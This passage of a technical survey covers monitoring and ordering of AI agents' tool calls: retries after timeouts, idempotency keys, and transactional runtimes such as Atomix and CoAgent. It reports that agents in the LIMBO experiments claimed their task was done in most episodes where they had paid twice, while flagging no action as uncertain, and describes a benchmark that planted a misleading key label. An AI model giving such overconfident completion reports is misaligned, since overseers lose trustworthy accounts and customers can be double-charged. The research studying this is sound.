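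One direction is fairly intuitive, because operators such as "until" can't count how many positions an event occupies. For the other direction, take an insensitive rule and consider only sequences without adjacent repeats. If the current event is *a*, the next one must be something else, so we can replace X φ with

*a* ∧ (*a* U (¬*a* ∧ φ)),

and combine the versions for each possible *a* with "or". The new formula agrees with the old one on every sequence without adjacent repeats. Since neither formula is sensitive to stuttering, they also agree on all the others. Peled and Wilke worked with infinite sequences, but this argument also works for finite logs.

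Deleting adjacent repeats doesn't change the verdicts of rules 1 and 2, so it is safe but unnecessary for them. It can change the verdicts of rules 3 and 4, so the monitor needs evidence that the two entries belong to one operation. Rewriting rule 3 without "next" doesn't avoid the problem. For example, G(*r* → (*r* W G ¬*r*)) allows any number of refunds as long as they are all adjacent, so it passes *v r r e* whether the second *r* is a retry or a second payment to Ana.

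Agents often do something else before they retry, such as looking up whether the first attempt worked. The log *r q r*, where *r* is a refund and *q* is a lookup, doesn't stutter, so the theorem doesn't justify shortening it. Deleting one of the refunds can change the verdict even on rules that don't use "next".

| Log | Rule | Full log | Without the second refund | Without the first refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
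| *r e r* | 2. Every refund is eventually followed by an email | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| *r v r* | 1. No refund before the check | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

In the first row, the agent's refund request times out. The agent emails Ana to confirm the refund, then sends the request again. If the first attempt moved the money and the second did nothing, the email followed the refund. If only the second attempt moved the money, the email confirmed a refund that hadn't happened yet. The entry a monitor should keep therefore depends on which attempt took effect.

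In the second row, removing the first refund hides that the agent requested a refund before checking the customer. This matters if the rule is about the agent's requests, even if the first request never reached the payment service. A monitor can preserve this evidence by keeping every attempt as an issue event and adding a separate effect event when it knows an effect occurred.

### What tool interfaces declare

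A monitor or client could use a tool's description to decide whether repeating a call is harmless. The Model Context Protocol's schema defines three relevant hints, with the following meanings and defaults.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not just additions | True |
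| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |

The hints about whether a tool may destroy data and whether it is safe to repeat apply only if the tool isn't read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, may destroy data and isn't safe to repeat.

In an article on these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client could use `idempotentHint`. But in the spending limit example, the tool that sets the limit qualifies for the hint, and retrying it after a timeout still left the company with the wrong limit. The hint covers only a repeat that acts on the state left by the first call, not a late attempt that takes effect after a newer change.

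The hint also applies to a whole tool, although whether a call is safe to repeat may depend on its arguments. If a payment tool takes an optional idempotency key, repeating a call is safe with the key and unsafe without it. The hint doesn't supply a key. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that a tool that accepts one can declare this only among its ordinary inputs, so a client has to learn how each tool accepts a key.

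In that paper's census of tools, the most common combination of hints marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open to the outside world. It accounts for 39.9% of the tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher is excluded. The "idempotent" hint adds no information for these tools, because they are already marked read-only.

Even an informative hint may be false. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. An honest developer could also overlook an effect, such as an email that the tool sends with every call, and nothing in the protocol would detect the mistake. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency, and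 that clients may implement it badly or not at all.

### What a log has to record

Two calls with the same tool and arguments may not be attempts at the same operation, because the shop might owe Ana two identical refunds. Request identifiers in the Model Context Protocol don't reliably show which calls belong together either. When a server needs more information to finish a call, the client sends the call again with the answer, and the protocol requires a new identifier for the second request. One operation can therefore have two identifiers even when nothing has failed.

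The log therefore needs an identifier for the operation itself. The agent's software has to create it before the first attempt and keep it through every retry, including after a crash. The log also needs a separate record of each attempt, with its exact arguments, its key, the service that received it and whatever is known about the outcome. If the service returns its own number for a refund, the log should include that too, because comparing the numbers shows whether two attempts produced one refund or two.

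Here is such a log for Ana's refund.

| Second | Operation | Attempt | Key | Outcome | Refund number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | K1 | Unknown (timeout at second 30) | |
| 31 | A | 2 | K1 | Confirmed | 8841 |

The log contains two attempts at one operation. Both carry K1, so there is at most one refund, provided the service deduplicates on the key and still has it stored. The second attempt confirms that there is at least one. Rule 3 therefore holds for operations and effects but fails for attempts. If the second attempt had carried K2, rule 3 would be undecided for effects, because the first attempt might have moved the money or might still do so.

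The software can assign these identifiers reliably only to retries that it makes itself. If the model requests the same refund again three turns later, the software can't determine whether the request is a retry or a new refund. One option is to return the operation's identifier with the timeout error and require the model to include it in any retry. A call without an identifier would then count as a new operation, but the model could still omit the identifier from a retry, which would be miscounted. Some retries also happen below the level that the log records, for instance when a network library repeats a failed request without notifying the agent's software. The log would then show one attempt where the service received several, unless the library writes its own entries under the same operation.

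## Retrying when the outcome is unknown

When a refund request times out, the agent must decide whether to send it again without knowing what happened to the first one. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client should set a time limit for every request and, once the limit passes, cancel the request and stop waiting. But the payment service may already have moved the money, or may still move it.

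Suppose the agent requests Ana's 60-euro refund, gets a timeout and immediately looks up her refunds. At least three histories fit the timeout.

| What happened to the first request | Lookup finds | Refunds if the agent stops | Refunds if it resends without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service never executed it | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The service executed it, but the response got lost | One refund | 1 | 2 |
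| It is still in flight and will take effect later | Nothing | 1 | 2 |

In all three cases, the log contains a refund request followed by a timeout. A lookup that returns current data can show that the refund has gone through. If the refund is missing, the lookup can't show whether it is still pending or will never happen. The agent should resend the request only if the refund will never happen.

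Li calls two outcomes observation-equivalent if the agent gets the same response with the same probability, and every lookup made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. A timeout is observation-equivalent under all three histories.

### Why checking first can fail

A careful agent looks for the effect of its first request and resends only if it finds none. Li proves that no policy of this kind is safe if a request can stay in flight for an unlimited time. For example, if a service doesn't accept idempotency keys and pays every refund request it receives, the result covers any policy that always completes the refund within *T* seconds of the timeout when the service never executed the first request.

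1. If the first request never executes, only another request can complete the refund. The policy must therefore resend at some moment within *T* seconds.
2. Now suppose the first request takes effect δ seconds after the timeout, where δ is greater than *T*. Until then, every response and lookup is the same as if the request had never executed.
3. The policy's actions depend only on what it observes, so it resends at the same moment as before.
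4. The second request pays Ana, and the first pays her again when it takes effect.

Li states the result for δ > *T* + λ, where λ is the time before a lookup shows a new effect. The argument also works under the weaker condition δ > *T*, because the lag λ only hides the effect for longer.

A more patient policy has a larger *T*, so only a longer delay can defeat it. The proof leaves the agent three options. It can sometimes leave the refund unsent, get information that ordinary lookups don't provide, or rely on a known bound on the delay. If every request takes effect within Δ seconds of the timeout or not at all, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds, check, and safely resend if the refund isn't there.

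Li's other proposition is that an agent using keys doesn't need to find out what happened before retrying. The agent puts a key on the first attempt and resends with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The service has to execute each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and continue an interrupted batch where it stopped.

The policy works in all three histories above, and also when the service completes only part of a batch or receives a request twice. Every attempt carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, even if an attempt arrives late. The agent stops only after an acknowledgement, so at least one has taken effect by then.

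### The LIMBO experiments

To measure how agents behave in these situations, Li built LIMBO, a simulated company with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Only billing charges and posts on one social platform accept idempotency keys. Some lookups return data that is up to three minutes old, and one platform has no lookup for posts.

In LIMBO, agents perform twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers and then emailing the finance team. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. LIMBO can inject twelve faults, including lost responses, misleading server errors, late effects, half-finished batches and double deliveries. It grades each run, or episode, against a ledger of every effect.

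Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal agent loop and three production harnesses (programs that run a model as an agent): GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. These are the duplicate rates in the minimal loop for six frontier models and two weaker ones.

| What happened to the request | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
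| It took effect, but the service returned a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight at the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always handled a lost response correctly because they checked before resending. Checking failed when the request was still in flight. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement, got a timeout, listed the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The original post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault and avoided a duplicate by asking a human operator, who could see what had happened to the request.

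All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them waited for the lookup's documented lag, counting from the timeout. But the lag starts only when the request takes effect, and the agents had no way to know when that would be.

A lookup could even make things worse. Among writes that weren't safe to repeat, frontier models duplicated 28% of those they could check with an up-to-date lookup and 13% of those they couldn't check at all. Agents usually asked the operator when they had no lookup, but trusted an empty result when they had one.

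Double delivery causes no error, so the agent has no reason to check for it. Only a key on the original request can help. Li added key support to every write that wasn't already safe to repeat, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults, although Li had changed only the tools and their descriptions.

Automatic retries mattered more than the choice of harness, which made little difference. When software below the model silently repeated failed calls, as many client libraries do, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If an action succeeded but its response was lost, the software repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened.

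Agents rarely reported the duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An agent's final report is therefore poor evidence that a customer was paid only once.

LIMBO's services are simulated and Li chose the faults, so these rates don't show how often deployed agents pay twice. The agents may also have been unusually careful because they were told to make each action happen exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate for requests still in flight rose from 58% to 71% across six models.

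### What waiting costs

Li tested the exception allowed by the first proposition, which is to wait out a bound on the delay and then check whether the original request took effect. Software around the agent held back each repeated request until a set time, plus the lookup's lag, had passed since the original. In one version, late requests always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours. The table gives the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once and the average simulated episode length.

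| Policy | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added software | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% (3.8 min) | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys available on every write | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |

If the maximum delay is short and known, waiting works better than keys did in these tests, because agents sometimes forgot the key. With the variable delay, even an hour's wait was too short for 18% of the requests, though a wait of just over two hours would have covered them all. In practice, the agent doesn't know the maximum delay, and Li notes that few services document it.

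Li also tested a policy that knew which requests were still in flight and waited only as long as necessary. It succeeded in 99% of the episodes with variable delays, but those episodes still took an average of 19.5 minutes. A company might accept that delay for a refund but not for an urgent software fix.

### Whether the service honours the key

A key prevents duplicates only if the service checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twelve workflows in which a write took effect but the response was lost. Automatic retries produced duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding a key to every write reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services used the keys to detect repeats.

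Sah and colleagues then tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with all twelve services honouring keys. Duplicates disappeared, and the agents recovered in 97% of the trials in which they could do the task when there was no fault. The same two models had recovered in only 33% when most of the services ignored the keys.

Keys also failed when a fault interrupted a multi-step change partway through. In four such workflows, agents that retried with keys never recovered, while agents that checked first recovered in 26% of trials, all in one workflow. Li's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the service resumes interrupted work, which requires much more of the service than ignoring a repeated key.

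The service must also keep the key for as long as the client might retry. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* limits retries in the first version of its API to 24 hours after the original request, since Stripe may delete the key after that. If the outcome is still unknown by then, the client should look up the payment, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and read Stripe's event notifications, rather than resend the request with the old key or a new one.

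Keys therefore don't completely remove the need for a time bound. Chargebee keeps keys for 30 minutes, and about 27% of delays drawn from LIMBO's variable distribution are longer than that, so some of LIMBO's late requests would arrive after their keys had expired.

Telling the agent to resend a request until it is acknowledged can also fail. With Stripe's first interface, the agent may keep getting the same saved server error, even though Stripe warns that the request may have had an effect. A conflict error can be more informative because it may mean a request with the same key is still running.

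### Whether the agent keeps the key

In LIMBO's tests of late requests with keys available on every write, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, 68% produced a duplicate. Both retries with a changed key also produced duplicates.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, isolated the decision to retry. A model is told that a request timed out and that a lookup found nothing, and it chooses one action. The benchmark then works out what that action would do in each history compatible with the evidence. A retry is justified if

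the key it uses guarantees no second effect, or in every compatible history the first attempt has ended without an effect.

"Ended" means that the first attempt can't take effect later. An empty lookup doesn't establish this, so the outcomes are as follows.

| Action | Never executed | Still in flight | Took effect, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 effect | 1 effect | 1 effect |
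| Retry with another key or none | 1 effect | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Leave the matter unresolved | 0 effects | 1 effect | 1 effect |

RetryBench counts an unprotected retry as unjustified even when it happens to work, while LIMBO penalizes only duplicates that actually occur. A company therefore needs a measure like RetryBench's to judge its agent's decisions, and a ledger like LIMBO's to know how much money left its account.

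Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, such as creating an issue or a release. In 960 of them, the prompt included the original key and an explanation that reusing it was safe. Some prompts also included a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the original key in all 40 decisions without the second key, and in 39 of 40 when the second key was labeled "Alternative key string". When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna chose the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the second key in 11, and left the other 19 unresolved.

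Three new phrasings of each kind gave a similar gap, with 113 correct choices out of 120 for one kind and 27 for the other. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the original key every time under the first set of wordings, so the weakness may be specific to Luna. Because the key was planted, the error rate is not a good estimate for ordinary use. The result still suggests that software, rather than the model, should store the key and attach it to retries, as Li also recommends.

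In the remaining 768 decisions, the prompt offered no key and didn't explain that the lookup might be out of date. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried in 84% of them, though the rule would not justify any of these retries. They retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of actions. Li also found that removing the statements about lag from LIMBO's tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%.

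GPT-5.6 Sol left all 128 decisions unresolved in a supporting test for RetryBench, but it duplicated 65% of the late requests in LIMBO. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can leave one decision unresolved and still send another request later in a longer episode, which could explain the apparent conflict. The tasks and settings also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

### Software that checks before it retries

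In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) moved the check from the model to a wrapper around each tool. The wrapper sends the call with a key. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly, then runs a tool-specific test of whether the intended result is in place. It reports success if the result is there, checks again if the test is inconclusive, and resends the call with the same key if the result is missing.

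The experiment tested Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 runs across two simulated tasks and three fault levels. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

The comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so these gains are relative to blind retries. When Li gave agents in LIMBO a similar wrapper, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once changed by at most one percentage point for three frontier models and rose from 59% to 62% for a weaker one. The two results are compatible because the frontier models already checked for themselves, and the wrapper's lookup, like their own checks, couldn't find a request that was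 still in flight.

In a separate test by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, checking without ever resending did at least as well as the full wrapper.

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check and never resend | About 80% | About 20% |
| Check, then resend if the result is missing | About 72% | About 28% |

This fits Li's first proposition, since an agent risks paying twice each time it resends a request after an empty lookup. But an agent that never resends leaves the requests that really failed undone. Which version is better therefore depends on how often requests fail without any effect.

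The wrapper's key also has a weakness. The wrapper computes it from the agent, the action, its arguments and the current time interval, so if the model repeats a call in a later interval, the call gets a new key.

A wrapper can also make a model less careful. One of Li's versions told the model that the wrapper would check before any repeat. With that version, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-request episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

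### What a rule can conclude after a timeout

Suppose a company wants exactly one refund for Ana, which combines rule 3 ("at most one refund") with a requirement for at least one. A monitor that checks every linearization returns "undetermined" if the verdicts differ. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, applies the same test to every execution compatible with the observations. These executions may differ in which events occurred as well as in their order.

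After one request and a timeout, Ana may end up with no refund or one, so "exactly one refund" is undecided. If the agent resends the request without an idempotency key and gets an acknowledgement, she will have one refund or two. The log now establishes "at least one", but "exactly one" remains undecided even after the session ends.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for monitors that combine evidence from several parts of a system. If messages can go missing, no monitor can always give a correct and definite verdict by a deadline. The proof, like Li's, compares two runs that look identical to the observer, one with a violation whose evidence was lost and one with no violation.

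Incomplete records can prove a violation more easily than they can prove compliance. Two genuine records of separate refunds prove that Ana received two, whatever else is missing, but a single record doesn't prove that there was only one, because another may not have arrived. Kekatos and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each source number its events and regularly report its latest number and the time it covers. The monitor can then check whether it has every event up to that time.

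For a refund, the monitor also has to rule out effects that haven't happened yet, because a complete ledger may correctly show one refund at noon and two at one o'clock. The following evidence would settle whether another refund could still happen.

| Evidence added to the log | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The service's complete ledger, read after no request can still take effect | The exact number of refunds |
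| A final status for every request the service received, including repeated deliveries | The exact number, if each status says whether money moved and can't change later |
| One key on every attempt, at a service that honours it and still remembers it | At most one refund |
| The same key and an acknowledgement that the refund succeeded | Exactly one refund |
| A known bound on delays, and a complete lookup after it has passed | The exact number of refunds |

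The status has to show whether the call took effect, not just what happened to the connection. "Cancelled" is not enough if the service may have moved the money before it cancelled the request. A ledger also has to keep refunds that the shop later reversed.

Finally, the monitor has to match the service's records to the agent's intended action. Stripe recommends storing the client's own identifier with each object created. If the agent's software puts the operation's identifier there, an auditor can find every refund belonging to that operation, even if the response never reached the agent.

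## Making the runtime enforce an order

If the runtime makes calls take effect in a fixed order, a company can keep its ordinary rules and check them against an ordinary log. The simplest way is to limit the model to one call per turn. But most rules relate only a few of an agent's calls, so the runtime often needs to wait at only one point.

### One wait in the right place

In the running example, the email *e* already has to follow the refund *r*, so to satisfy rule 1 the agent only has to add a wait for the result of the identity check *v* before it sends the refund. All four rules then hold, because *v r e* is the only order left. Waiting for the check before sending the email wouldn't be enough, because *r v e* would still be possible.

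To compare running times, suppose the agent also makes two lookups that no rule mentions. The model takes 2 seconds to write each turn. The check takes 4 seconds, the refund 2, the email 1 and each lookup 3. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates an agent's running time by adding up the model's time and the slowest call's time for each turn. The second row below replaces the slowest call's time with the combined time of the check and refund, which run in sequence.

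| Plan | Calls in each turn | Total time | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | *v*, *r* and both lookups; then *e* | 6 + 3 = 9 s | Undetermined |
| The software holds the refund until the check returns | *v*, *r* and both lookups; then *e* | 8 + 3 = 11 s | Holds |
| The model waits for the check | *v* and both lookups; then *r*; then *e* | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 s | Holds |
| One call per turn | Five turns | 10 + 13 = 23 s | Holds |

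The wait adds 2 or 4 seconds, while one call per turn adds 14. The 11-second plan is faster because the model requests the refund before it has the check's result. If the check fails, the software has to cancel the refund itself.

The last two plans assume the model requests the check first. If it requests the refund first, an ordinary monitor can block the refund, because the order is no longer in doubt.

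The test for order-invariance shows where each rule needs a wait. Rule 4 is much harder to enforce than rule 1, because the runtime has to keep any other call from happening between the refund and the email. Waiting doesn't help with rule 3, which only counts refunds.

For some agents, even a limit of one call per turn would add little time. Yu and colleagues analysed 212 recorded runs on long coding tasks. The average run had 266 calls in 242 turns and spent 9,315 seconds in tools. Running calls from the same turn in parallel saved only 54 of those seconds. Separating the calls would therefore add about 0.6% to the tool time and require the model to write up to 24 more turns.

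TomasuLLM, Yu and colleagues' runtime, saves more time by starting calls before the model has requested them. A small model predicts the next calls, and the runtime executes them in private copies of the workspace. When the main model requests a call, the runtime checks that the prediction matches, that the files the early call read are still current, and that its result and effects are still valid. It then publishes the results in the order of the main model's requests. This made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times faster on three coding benchmarks, and an audit of 4,010 checks found no wrongly accepted result. But the runtime can't keep a network send inside a private copy, so it runs those calls serially, and a call that issues a refund or sends an email would be no faster.

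### Serializability

When several agents share data, one agent can change something between another agent's calls, even if each agent waits for its own results. Databases deal with this by grouping operations into transactions. A run is serializable if it is equivalent to running the transactions one at a time in some order. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, treat each agent's whole task as one transaction and require two things of that order:

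- every read returns what it would have returned in that order;
- every piece of data ends with the value that order would have produced.

In one example, two agents worked on the same cluster of online services. One was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software, and the other was making a test copy of one of these services, `geo`. The copying agent read `geo`'s version before the repair, and the repairing agent listed the services to fix before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the copy ended up with the faulty version.

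No serial order gives this result. The copying agent must run before the repairing agent because it read the faulty version, but the repairing agent must run before the copying agent because its list didn't include the copy. These requirements form a cycle, and databases commonly ensure serializability by preventing such cycles.

Linearizability is the condition for treating a call as a single instant. Serializability instead applies to transactions, which can contain many calls, and its serial order doesn't have to match real time. Strict serializability requires the order to match real time, but still leaves it open when two transactions overlap.

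### Atomix: waiting until earlier work is finished

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime of the same name that separates running a call from making its effects final. The runtime groups calls into transactions, each usually covering one phase of an agent's work, and uses numbers called epochs to sequence the work. Each resource, such as a customer's order, has a frontier, which tracks how far the runtime has settled work on it.

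Let *e*(*T*) be the highest epoch of any read or effect in transaction *T*. *T* can commit only if

frontier(*x*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *x* that *T* read or may change.

The coordinating software may raise frontier(*x*) to *e* only when every transaction on *x* with a lower epoch has committed or aborted.

Atomix treats effects differently depending on whether it can delay or undo them.

| Effect | Example | Before commit | If the transaction aborts |
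|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking | Happens immediately | Atomix runs a compensating call, such as a cancellation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | Waits | Atomix discards it |

Suppose one agent is cancelling Ana's order in epoch 1, while another is changing its delivery address and emailing her in epoch 2.

1. Both agents read version 7 of the order.
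2. The second agent finishes first. The address changes immediately, but Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. The coordinating software seals the second transaction, so no more calls can join it. The order's frontier is still 1, so the transaction waits.
4. The cancellation commits. The order moves to version 8 and its frontier to 2.
5. The second transaction passes the frontier test, but it read version 7, which is now out of date. Atomix aborts it, restores the old address and discards the email.
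6. The agent tries again and finds that the order has been cancelled.

This design can also enforce rule 1. If the check and the refund are in one transaction and Atomix treats the refund as irreversible, the refund can't go out until the check has returned, because sealing requires every call to have finished. A test just before the commit could also stop the refund if the check failed. But the refund's confirmation number doesn't exist until after the commit, so an email that quotes it has to be in a later transaction.

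Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with four agents making conflicting changes to the same order. The table gives averages over 100 runs with simulated planning delays.

| Method | Conflicting writes per run | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 ms |
| A lock during each call | 4.91 | 0 ms |
| A lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms |

Locking each call barely helped because the agents released the lock between reading and writing. Atomix's zero waiting time counts only time spent blocked, not work that an agent has to repeat. In a harder test with real model calls and injected faults, agents using Atomix waited 635 milliseconds per run, and 27 of 30 runs had none of the tracked errors. With a workflow lock, agents waited 1,651 milliseconds per run, and 22 runs had none of those errors.

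Holding back emails also worked. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400. Both sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. But when the developers wrongly described the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. Listing too few resources for a tool caused conflicts in 66 of 200 trials, and raising a frontier too early put commits out of order in all 200.

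The experiments found no cycles between conflicting transactions, but Lyu and colleagues point out that Atomix has no proof of serializability for whole agents.

### CoAgent: fixing the order at launch

CoAgent, the runtime that Lyu and colleagues built, gives each agent a rank before it starts. The agents run at the same time, but the result should be the same as if they had run one by one in order of rank. CoAgent does this in four ways:

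- It filters reads, so that an agent sees writes by agents of the same or lower rank but not those by agents of higher rank.
- If a lower-ranked agent later changes something a higher-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the reader, which decides whether its plan needs repair.
- If a write arrives after one that should follow it, CoAgent can undo the later-ranked write, apply the new one and then redo the other. Each reversible tool has to supply a way to undo its work.
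- It holds back calls that no tool can undo, such as payments and emails, until all lower-ranked agents have committed.

Suppose a company card has a limit of 500 euros. Agent 1 is going to set it to 100, and agent 2 is going to raise it by 10%. Agent 2 acts first, so the limit becomes 550. When agent 1's write arrives, CoAgent restores 500, sets the limit to 100 and reapplies the 10% increase. The final limit is 110, as if agent 1 had gone first. If agent 2 had instead set the limit to 300, CoAgent would have left it there, because agent 1's write would have made no difference to the final value.

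In the `geo` example, CoAgent notified the copying agent that the version had changed. The agent corrected that one setting and kept the rest of its work. This took 6.4 seconds after the repair, compared with about 29 seconds to abort and start again.

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with two standard database methods, running ten trials on each of ten pairs of conflicting tasks. Two-phase locking makes agents hold locks until they commit. Optimistic control lets them run freely but restarts an agent if another has changed data it used.

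| Method | Speed relative to running serially | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 aborts per trial and 1.83× the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | Correctness about 5% below serial, with 1.15× the tokens |

Lyu and colleagues designed the pairs to conflict, so these figures don't show how often ordinary agents would need such protection. CoAgent's guarantee also depends on the model, because the proof assumes that an agent always repairs its plan correctly after a notification. In 5 of the 100 trials, the agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant, so a company that uses CoAgent to enforce a rule has to allow for such mistakes.

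### The cost of locking and snapshot isolation

Khan measured the overhead of more conventional methods for preventing stale reads, where an agent commits work based on a value that another agent has since changed. The measurements covered three small workflows. In edit-review, an editor and a reviewer work on the same document. In plan-execute, one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. In triage, three agents report a problem, set its priority and resolve it.

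Khan ran 100 sessions of each workflow under each method with GPT-4o. Under snapshot isolation, each agent works from a snapshot of the data, and when an agent commits a write, the runtime checks what that agent read.

| Method | Edit-review | Plan-execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The figures are the share of sessions with a stale read. The remaining 3% came from agents that read data and passed on a decision without writing anything, so the runtime never checked what they had read. A stricter version, serializable snapshot isolation, checks these reads too.

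Locking had little effect on cost except in triage, where it raised the cost per thousand sessions from $3.23 to $5.21 with GPT-4o and from $12.36 to $27.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation showed no clear difference in average cost, though it used about 8% more tokens in plan-execute in a more sensitive paired comparison.

The low costs in edit-review are partly misleading because both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. A company that needed the review would have to pay for the review again.

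In another test, Khan had up to 16 agents compete for the same data. Under snapshot isolation, the percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the abort rate, so agents used about 11% more tokens when a tenth of attempts aborted. This helps explain why optimistic control used so many extra tokens in Lyu and colleagues' test, where the tasks caused an abort in almost every trial. Locking used few extra tokens in Khan's test, but estimated running times rose several-fold with 16 agents because the agents had to wait for one another.

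### Does a serializable run justify a linear log?

A supporter of ordinary rules could argue that a serializable run is equivalent to a sequence, so a monitor can check that sequence and give a reliable verdict. This argument needs three more premises.

*The monitor reads the serial order, not the log order.* In the card example, the log lists agent 2's 10% increase and then agent 1's change to 100. A monitor that applied these entries in order would compute a limit of 100, but the actual limit is 110. To get the serial order, the monitor needs the ranks from CoAgent or the commit order from Atomix. It also has to distinguish queuing an email from sending it. If the email can't be recalled, a rule about sending it should refer only to the actual send.

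Even the correct serial order may differ from the order a recipient sees. Suppose the runtime emails Ana that her refund is under review, then that it has gone through. If the first email is delayed, she may read them in the opposite order and think there is a new problem. The monitor can use the serial order to check rules about when the runtime sent the emails, but not rules about when Ana received or read them. If a service has other clients, the runtime's serial order also omits their writes, so the monitor can't use it to tell when those writes happened.

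The rule must also depend only on properties that the equivalence preserves. Suppose one agent checks Ana's identity and another refunds her, in separate transactions that use different data. Either order gives the same reads and the same final state, so the run is serializable even if the refund went out first. A monitor could then receive the serial order *v r* and report that rule 1 holds.

One remedy is to have the refund read the check's result and proceed only if that result is "cleared". If the status wasn't already "cleared" and only the check can set it, the check must come before the refund in every equivalent serial order. This turns the rule into a data dependency, which the runtime can protect.

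Undoing effects causes a related problem. In the serial order, the card's limit goes from 500 to 100 to 110, so the rule "the limit never exceeds 500" holds. But the real limit was 550 for a while, and someone could have spent the extra money. Similarly, sending an apology doesn't undo an email. *Eureka* (2026) states that a task can't be serializable from end to end if it takes an irreversible outside action before validation and nothing can delay, deduplicate or compensate for that action. Holding back the email avoids this problem, but a transaction can still fail partway through. If it contains both an irreversible refund and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the refund may succeed and the email may fail, which violates rule 2.

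The email example has the same problem. Ana's inbox ends up with the same set of messages whichever is sent first, so an equivalence that compares only that set can't support a rule about their order. The runtime could fix the sending order by treating the inbox as a shared resource, but it still wouldn't control delivery.

*Every relevant effect passes through the runtime.* If staff can also issue refunds directly through the payment service, the runtime may record one refund for Ana while a staff member issues another. Rule 3 then holds for the runtime's transactions but not for the payment service. The runtime also can't hold back an email sent outside it, and mail servers may deliver several messages to Ana out of order.

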